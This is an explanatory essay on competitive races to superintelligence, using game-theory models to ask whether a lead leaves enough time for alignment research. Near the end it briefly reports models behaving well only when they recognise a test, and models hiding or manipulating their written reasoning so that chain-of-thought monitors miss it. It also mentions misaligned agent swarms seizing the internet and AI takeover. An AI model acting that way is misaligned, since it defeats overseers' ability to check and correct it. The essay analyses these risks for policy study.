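# Can AI safety research keep pace when the first to superintelligence wins?

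## Whether competition leaves enough time and money for alignment

An AI race is a contest among companies or countries to be first to build a more capable kind of AI. The most consequential is the race to superintelligence, AI that clearly outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out, but this one is typical. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers who expect a large reward for arriving first have a reason to use their time, computing power and staff to move faster rather than to work on alignment. They may then build a superintelligence before they know how to align it.

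Some leaders of the competing AI companies share that worry. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies would join. "I think so," he replied, according to an extract from Robert Wright's newsletter in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). On a panel there with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good. Amodei, who expects AI to match humans across the board sooner than Hassabis does, told him, "I prefer your timelines," and later said, "I wish we had five to 10 years," according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. When the moderator remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology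 at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to get an "enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down."

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin their model of an AI race, in *Racing to Ruin*, with these remarks. They attribute the words "I would prefer that" to Amodei, as does the newsletter report they cite, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. But the Forum's transcript and a second one, in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), attribute the words to Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little, since Amodei said much the same in other words.

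### Too little time, or too small a share

Capability research is work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work that mainly lowers the chance that they cause serious harm, and alignment research is the largest part of it for present purposes. The safety tax is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what goes into it: collecting and curating data, testing, studying social effects and sometimes doing new technical research. The developer may also lose performance (the paper's example is a speed limit on self-driving cars) and revenue from products it decides not to build. A company with no rival close behind can accept these losses and still arrive first, but a company in a close race may lose its place.

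Competition does not make companies neglect safety in every industry. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they do not sacrifice safety to do so is that regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of a failure. Those pressures are weaker for AI companies, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and partly because a large enough accident would cost more than any company could pay.

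Pessimists about the AI race make two claims. The first is that a race leaves too few months between the point where researchers can study dangerous systems and the point where somebody builds a superintelligence. Hassabis was talking about this at Davos when he called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space." The second is that a race gives safety research too small a share of the staff, computing power and money. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, makes both claims. It argues that very rapid progress would leave hardly any time to develop new methods of control, and that a race would also give states a reason to move resources from control research to capability research.

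Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and assigns 100 of them to safety for the 24 months before it finishes, for a total of 2,400 researcher-months. Then a rival appears. If the developer halves its schedule and leaves everyone where they are, safety research gets 1,200 researcher-months. It gets the same amount if the developer keeps the schedule but moves 50 people from safety to capability. Hiring 50 more safety researchers would fully make up for the loss in the second case. In the first case, hiring 100 more would restore the total but might not produce the same progress, because 200 people cannot always do in one year what 100 can do in two, especially when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A race could also attract so much investment that safety research grows even as its share of the budget shrinks. So evidence that competition leaves less time for safety research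 is not automatically evidence that it leaves less money, or vice versa.

Economists were modelling research races between firms by 1979. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a race could push AI projects to skimp on safety. He drew on a model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, which Roussel and colleagues credit as the first formal account of this race to the bottom.

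### A race between two labs

A small example shows where the incentive to rush comes from. Two equally able labs are close to building superintelligence, and each must choose whether to work carefully or rush without knowing the other's choice. The first to build it gets 1 and the other gets *v*, a number between 0 and 1, so the first-mover prize is 1 − *v*. A catastrophe leaves both labs with 0. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful and 30% if at least one rushes. Each lab wins half the time if they make the same choice, but a lab that rushes alone always wins.

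A lab's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what it can then expect from the race. When both labs are careful, for example, its expected payoff is 0.95 × (1 + *v*)/2. The table gives one lab's payoff for two values of *v*.

| This lab | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff if *v* = 0 | Payoff if *v* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 0.475 | 0.76 |
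| Rushed | Careful | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Careful | Rushed | 30% | 0 | 0.42 |
| Rushed | Rushed | 30% | 0.35 | 0.56 |

When *v* = 0, the winner takes everything. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 0.70 by rushing and 0.475 by being careful. If its rival rushes, it gets 0.35 by rushing and nothing by being careful. Rushing is better either way, so both labs rush, and each gets 0.35 when it could have had 0.475 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own) is for both labs to rush.

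Now suppose that only the loser's payoff changes, with *v* rising from 0 to 0.6. The loser still does fairly well, perhaps because the winner's technology spreads. Rushing remains the best reply to a rival that rushes (0.56 against 0.42), but the best reply to a careful rival is now to be careful as well (0.76 against 0.70). There are two Nash equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both rushing, and both labs prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

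Being "careful" could mean spending more time, such as six more months of testing before the final training run, or more money, such as having a larger fraction of the staff work on alignment throughout. The incentive to skimp has the same form in both cases.

### Enforcement and assurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, promises don't help, because a lab that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 0.225 by rushing, and its rival knows this. Someone has to change the payoffs. If a government could impose an expected penalty of more than 0.225 on any lab that rushes, mutual care would become stable. A penalty above 0.35 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

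The assurance game needs no penalty, because a lab that trusts its rival enough will be careful of its own accord. How much trust is enough? Askell and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the expected payoff from cooperating, weighted by the probability *p* that the other side cooperates, must exceed the expected payoff from defecting. With *v* = 0.6 that means

0.76*p* + 0.42(1 − *p*) > 0.70*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*),

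which holds when *p* is above 0.7. Each lab must be more than 70% confident that the other will be careful. That is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor, and two labs that would both rather be careful could easily fall short of it and rush. If *v* rises to 0.9, 15% is enough.

In this game, the labs need evidence from each other, which can come from inspections or from public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests a conditional commitment, in which one side credibly binds itself to hold back if the other does. Askell and colleagues add that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is true of only some changes. Anyone designing an agreement between AI developers would therefore like to know which game the developers are in, and the safe assumption is the prisoner's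 dilemma.

In the example, the switch comes at a *v* of about 0.47. A higher catastrophe risk can have the same effect as a smaller first-mover prize. If rushing carried a risk above 52.5%, the labs would be in an assurance game even with *v* = 0, because a lone rusher would usually win nothing.

The choice to value catastrophe at 0 also matters. With *v* = 0, a lab regards losing to its rival as exactly as bad as catastrophe, which is strange if catastrophe includes human extinction. If the lab instead values catastrophe at −1 and losing at 0, mutual care is worth 0.425 and rushing alone is worth 0.40, so the winner-takes-all race also becomes an assurance game, but only just. Each lab would need to be over 93% confident that the other will take care before it does so itself.

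Governments may reason as though losing control of a superintelligence and letting a rival dominate were equally bad. *The Manhattan Trap* gives the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If American leaders consider Chinese military dominance as bad as loss of control, they accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. By the same arithmetic, they would hold back if they had enough assurance to put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

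### Which game the developers are in

Journalists usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer used the term for the executives at Davos, and Axios used it in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned for an international way to slow development. Several academic papers disagree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the position of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes that racing serves a country's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race is a trust dilemma. According to the paper, racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and in that case the risks of war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home are so high that each side would rather nobody built it.

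That argument works for governments that believe in the dangers. A government that thinks loss of control is far-fetched has different payoffs and may well be in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk. Roussel and colleagues get both results from one model of two states, depending on how much each state fears an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to how much it values winning. When this relative fear is low, racing is the only stable outcome. Over some range of higher levels, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable.

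The Davos remarks are weaker evidence than they look, because a joint pause beats a joint race in both versions of the two-lab game, and Hassabis could have given the same answer in either. Asking whether Google DeepMind would keep going after its rivals had stopped would be a better test, but Chang did not ask that. Wright made a related argument that the answer was easy to give because nobody expects the other companies to agree soon. Amodei's comments are a bit more informative because he treated his two kinds of rival differently. With China he wanted enforcement or, failing that, a ban on selling it advanced chips. With China out of the race, he said, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out." He apparently sees the race with China as a prisoner's dilemma and the one with Hassabis as closer to an assurance game,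 although no one has tested the latter view.

Real races also differ from the example in ways that could help or hurt. Developers are rarely evenly matched. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this inequality can lead the leader to pause out of fear while the laggard races on, hoping to overtake it. Developers also meet more than once, so they can build trust and retaliate. Askell and colleagues think one-shot games tend to be too pessimistic for this reason, but they say very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game.

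The example also treats catastrophe as a one-time risk. Models that follow a race through time instead use a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A constant hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over one year and 21% over two. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it falls to zero when development stops. While the hazard is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Once it is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. So the same two companies could start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end up in an assurance game as their systems become more dangerous.

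## What being first is worth

In the two-lab example, both labs rushed when the loser got nothing, but both could be careful when the loser got 60% of the winner's payoff. People who favour racing usually believe that whoever builds superintelligence first wins almost everything, which is close to the first case.

### How much risk the prize justifies

Suppose a developer can either race or concede to a careful rival. If it races, it causes a catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise wins. Winning is worth *W*, conceding is worth *L*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)*W*, so it pays as long as

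*p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

If second place is worth 90% as much as first place, the developer should accept a risk of up to 10%. If it is worth half as much, the developer should accept up to 50%, and if it is worth nothing, any risk short of certainty.

As in the two-lab example, the answer changes if a catastrophe is worse than losing. If a catastrophe is worth −*D* and *L* is still 0, racing is better than conceding only while *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. At that risk, racing is better only if a catastrophe is less than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. A government that takes human extinction seriously would probably consider it far worse than that and concede.

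But the rule also assumes that the rival is careful. If the rival is about to take the same gamble, conceding does not remove the danger.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this point. Two players compete to deploy a superintelligence of value *V*. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π it works as intended, and the player that did not deploy it, the follower, gets a share *S* of the value. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

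- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both players bear the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain overall only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it.

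For example, if *I* = 1, *D* = 20, π = 0.8 and *S* = 0, the thresholds are 1.25 and 6.25. If *V* is 3, the leader expects −2.6 and the follower −4, so each player would rather lead. Doubling *D* to 40 raises the upper threshold to 11.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster makes the region larger and deters nobody. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first survives, so a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive.

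The most important assumption here is that somebody will deploy. If neither player does, both get 0 in the example, which is much better than −2.6. Tan leaves this option out because the model describes a race already under way, in which each player takes its rival's acceleration for granted. When states can still choose whether to start a race, as in a RAND Corporation model that Tan discusses, restraint can be stable if the danger is large enough. So the suicide region shows what a player would do if it were sure its rival was about to deploy, but it does not show that the rival has to deploy.

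The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. Tan considers a player that believes it is safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, it will deploy even a superintelligence that is worth nothing to it, because getting in first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 2, at a cost of 1. By the same formula, a player with those estimates reversed will lead only if *V* is above 4.3, and a larger *D* makes it more reluctant.

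Finally, Tan assumes that *S* is close to zero because superintelligence would let its owner dominate every field. A moderately larger share for the follower helps but doesn't remove the problem. If the follower gets 30% of the value, the lower threshold in the example rises from 1.25 to about 3.1, so neither player would rush when *V* is 3. The region disappears only when the follower gets about 44%, or four-fifths of what the leader gets.

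A lot depends on how badly the loser does. Arriving first might bring a lasting advantage in three main ways. AI that improves itself could widen the lead, or the leader could become powerful enough to dominate everyone else or keep the most profitable customers.

### Widening a lead through self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. This has begun in a small way. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If better AI makes research faster, capability should take less and less time to double.

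When progress speeds up, a lead of a fixed number of months becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. If capability doubles every *T* months, the leader's systems are 2^(3/*T*) times as capable as the rival's.

| Doubling time of capability | Leader's capability relative to a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times |
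| 6 months | 1.41 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

This happens only if progress keeps speeding up. Each generation of AI must speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down, and the leader needs enough chips to run the experiments. The rival must also stay three months behind. If it copies enough to cut the gap to one month, the eightfold advantage in the table falls to twofold.

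The advantage may not last, either. If progress levels off, the rival reaches the same plateau three months after the leader. To gain a permanent advantage from self-improvement, the leader would have to use its superior AI to secure its lead before the rival catches up.

The leading state would also have to keep control of its AI, because it wins nothing if the AI escapes that control, however far ahead the AI is. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that very fast self-improvement makes control harder.

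### How large the leads are

The top American AI companies have only small leads over one another. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes the two models as topping the index together.

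It isn't clear who is ahead, because different models lead on different tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra on a general index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of economically valuable work (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

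The gap between countries is larger. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, with a range of four to 14. News reports differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described China as closing it, while in November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both would be within the range of the past three years.

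Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly a capability becomes available to everybody. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart report six to seven months.

These figures may understate the real leads. *How far behind are open models* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported.

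Still, the advantage from self-improvement depends heavily on the length of the lead. Even if capability doubled every month, a company with a one-week lead would be less than 20% ahead. At the same rate, a country with a seven-month lead would be 128 times as capable as its rival. The American companies therefore have little reason to expect self-improvement to give them a lasting advantage over each other, unless one of them is hiding a much longer lead. It could, however, give the United States a lasting advantage over China.

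In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, because a small sprint can decide who wins. Near-parity can therefore encourage both sides to rush for a decisive victory even as it makes one less likely.

### How followers catch up

One way for a follower to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and the paid access that ordinary customers use is enough to do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that catching up is easier than pushing ahead, both because of distillation and because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. American companies and officials can make distillation harder, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on it and export controls on chips among the pressures on Chinese developers.

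A state can also steal the model itself. AI companies were at about level two or three on a five-level security scale when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025. The top level means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. The two philosophers thought reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

Stealing a model doesn't necessarily let the thief catch up with the leader. The stolen model is only as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft, and the thief needs chips and expertise to run and improve it. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That imbalance would matter a lot if AI systems did most of the research, because a country with seven times as much computing power could run far more of them. Smuggling makes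 up for some of the difference. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other advantage great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The usual argument is that AI able to do nearly all work would greatly speed up economic growth and weapons research, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority.

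Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the idea that some level of AI gives its owner power over everyone at the level below. The gap may have to be much larger, such as level 30 against level 15. They cite historical research suggesting that countries are slow to convert new general-purpose technologies into military dominance, and they note that strength in war depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. A superintelligence might design a better drone quickly, but the leading state would still need time to manufacture enough of them.

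Nuclear weapons make it even harder for the first to superintelligence to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent by locating the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart both and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The missile defence would have to be almost perfect, because if it stopped 95 of 100 warheads, the other five may still destroy five cities.

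A rival that sees such an advantage coming could sabotage the leader's data centres, attack them over the internet or bomb them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed using this threat as a deterrent. Under their system, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such attacks could stop progress permanently, since algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed large, vulnerable data centres. But a delay of a few months would usually be enough for the leader to lose its lead.

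A decisive strategic advantage is therefore possible, but being first is not enough to secure one. The leader would also need a large capability gap, a way around nuclear deterrence, and enough time to use both before rivals copied or attacked it. Self-improvement fast enough to produce the 64-fold gap in the table would make all three more plausible, which is why people who expect an intelligence explosion tend to take the winner-takes-all view more seriously.

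### Commercial leadership

A company could also profit from being first without dominating anybody. For the profit to last, it would have to keep its customers after rivals caught up, or keep producing a model worth a much higher price than the second-best one.

Current prices suggest that this is difficult. In November, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, which had been its best model when it came out in September. On the same day it offered the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which Artificial Analysis found to be on a par with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. More broadly, Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

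The company with the best model can still charge more for it in work where small differences are worth a lot, such as chip design or finance. But Kan and colleagues say that many tasks already do not justify paying for Fable 5.2. First place also helps a company raise money for the next model, which could extend its lead. Even so, several companies are selling models of similar quality, and the runners-up are earning well above zero. If sales were the whole prize, *L*/*W* would be fairly high, and a company should accept much less risk than in the winner-takes-all case.

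### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the doubts about decisive advantage to argue that it is not in a state's own interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

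They then cut two of the payoffs. The payoff for a joint race falls from 2 to 1 because such a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including takeover by misaligned AI, preventive war and misuse of AI by whoever controls it. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but these payoffs barely support that conclusion. Against a state that holds back, racing and holding back are now both worth 3. Against a state that races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. To break the tie, they suggest that cooperation would bring benefits of its own, which would turn the game into an assurance game. They also acknowledge that extinction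 may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which could lower the payoff for a joint race enough to make holding back the better reply even to a state that races.

The best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that a determined rival will create most of the danger anyway. If China racing alone carried a 25% risk of catastrophe and both countries racing carried 30%, the United States would add only five percentage points by joining, and would greatly reduce the chance of Chinese dominance. This is a milder form of Tan's cancellation. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

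They answer that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. Writing in 2025, they denied that an AGI race had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues still thought in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although the Associated Press described both countries as racing to develop more powerful models. The disagreement is about how much China's conduct depends on America's. The case for restraint is strong if China's conduct depends heavily on what America does, but much weaker if China would do the same thing either way.

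### Acting on a belief in the prize

The break-even rule explains a developer's choice only if *L* and *W* are the developer's own estimates. Suppose second place is really worth 90% as much as first place, so racing is worth a risk of at most 10%. A government that believes second place is worth only 10% as much will accept a risk of up to 90%.

American leaders have talked as though *L* were close to zero. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Axios reported that on 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join it. He said, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Bessent's remarks combine the two beliefs that matter most in Tan's model: that the loser gets nothing and that the rival will go ahead regardless. Someone who holds both has little reason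 to slow down, even if they think the technology is very dangerous.

Bessent was arguing against a pause and may have overstated his view, so we can't infer from his words how much risk the administration would accept. But other governments have to plan for the possibility that he meant what he said. Even if Chinese officials doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, they could worry about an American government that believes it would and is trying to build it first. They might speed up in response, and Americans would then take this as proof that China had been racing all along. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues add that in a crisis, fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack even if no such strike were possible.

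Bessent also spoke as if any pause would put China ahead. With an average lead of seven months, the United States might be able to spend some of that time on safety and still be first.

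## How much time alignment needs, and whether a lead can supply it

A seven-month lead is long for a race, but it may be too short to learn how to align a superintelligence. Nobody knows how long that will take. Some researchers think present methods are nearly good enough, while others think no race could leave enough time. Whether a lead is enough depends largely on how far staff and computing power can make up for a lack of time.

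### Work that is hard to hurry

Some alignment work can be done in parallel. For example, a developer with enough chips can test a model in 10,000 difficult situations at once. Other work is serial, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is largely serial. Developers would audit a model during training, look for the cause of any misalignment they find, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again with what they have learned. They would repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they would change the plan.

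Suppose one round takes eight weeks: three to find the cause of a failure, three to retrain the model and two to watch the new version at work. Twelve rounds take 96 weeks. If doubling the staff halves the time for finding causes, the total falls to 78 weeks. Doubling the computing power might do the same for retraining, and doing both would bring the total to 60 weeks. But some failures may appear only after a model has spent days on a long task, so the two weeks of watching remain. Even unlimited staff and computing power couldn't get the twelve rounds below 24 weeks, and a developer with less time than that would have to skip some rounds.

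A developer that is short of labour can hire people, move them from capability research or use AI for some of the work. If it is short of computing power, it can give safety research a larger share of its chips. But if it is short of calendar time, it has to delay building the dangerous system, and in a race it can do that without being overtaken only if it has a lead or its rivals slow down too. Extra money helps a little even then, because several teams can try different methods at once and may find a good one in fewer rounds.

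### Experiments on the right models

Time for alignment research is more useful when models are close to the dangerous level, because many experiments need such models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He says studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers current models an almost endless source of insight.

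A pause in 2023 would presumably have delayed today's models too, so it wouldn't have given researchers more time to study them before dangerous models arrived. Suppose informative models arrive in 2026 and dangerous ones in 2027. A one-year pause in 2023 delays both by a year, so the gap between them is still one year. A one-year pause in 2026, after the informative models arrive, extends the gap to two years. The early pause would have helped mainly with work that doesn't require advanced models, such as mathematical theory, training researchers and writing laws.

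Alignment research may also depend on capability research for its ideas. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that concrete advances in alignment have generally been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering. This wasn't useful until developers had built models that reason in writing. His argument counts against stopping capability research early and permanently, but much less against pausing it now, because researchers could spend a long time working out how to use the advances they already have.

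### Telling whether a method worked

A working alignment method does not help much until researchers know that it works. According to Pachocki, they have no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. For now, he considers being able to test alignment methods experimentally arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

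If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar situations. More computing power allows more tests, but it doesn't make them similar to what a superintelligence will encounter. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only during the test.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is OpenAI's main answer to this. The company tries not to reward or punish the written reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on the technique less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers often have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Checking a model could therefore take longer just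 as mistakes become more dangerous.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* warns that developers who use weaker AIs to align stronger ones may end up with ambiguous evidence about whether they have succeeded. They would then have to either gamble on deploying the system or hold it back. A developer with a year's lead could look for better evidence before deciding, but a two-week lead would leave too little time for that.

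### From no extra time to decades

The most optimistic researchers think alignment needs little or no extra time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, a race would do limited damage, although developers in a hurry would still have to apply existing alignment methods. But even 5% is a one-in-20 chance of extinction, and many people would want to spend some time reducing it.

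Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to advance alignment. He also worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that is the critical level, developers would have to halve their pace to gain one year on a 12-month timeline, or cut it to a fifth to gain two years on a six-month timeline.

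In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei stresses that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, takes the essay to imply that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he replies that this would take many years. He and his colleagues do not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work.

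Part of this disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. If the risk of catastrophe is 30% and each extra year of alignment research halves it, the risk falls to 7.5% after two years, but getting it below 0.1% takes more than eight. So Amodei could be right that two years would help enormously, and Lifland could also be right that making the risk very small would take many more. Real progress would be less regular. If alignment depends on one missing idea, the risk might stay near 30% for years and then fall suddenly.

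Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", but he doesn't estimate how many years alignment needs. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. This is notable because a slowdown could make OpenAI lose its place in the race. He still wants to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it, so he is not calling for research to stop.

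The most pessimistic view is that no speed compatible with a race is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, whoever built it. On their view, more rounds of auditing and retraining would not be enough, because the methods themselves are the problem. Some advocates of a global halt think finding and testing better methods could take decades.

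In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He says that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop. The comparison works only if slowing down doesn't help the driver see the edge. Amodei argues for slowing down because researchers would learn where the danger lies as they went, but Pachocki's account of monitoring suggests that the danger may be getting harder to see.

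These estimates lead to very different policies. If alignment needs no extra time, a developer can race with little loss of safety. If it needs one or two extra years, that is longer than the average American lead over China, so even under Amodei's estimate China would probably have to be slowed as well. If alignment takes many years, only an agreement between the two countries is likely to provide enough time. If present methods cannot work at all, no one benefits from being first.

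### Plans for different amounts of time

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, describes what its authors think governments should do. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also sketches alternatives for a world with less cooperation, and Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists these by letter. The table shows roughly how much extra time each would give alignment researchers.

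| Plan | What happens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China make a verified deal | About ten years |
| B | The United States sabotages China's progress | Its lead, plus any delay it can impose |
| C | The leader spends some of its lead on safety | Less than the lead |
| D | The leader races at full speed | Almost none |
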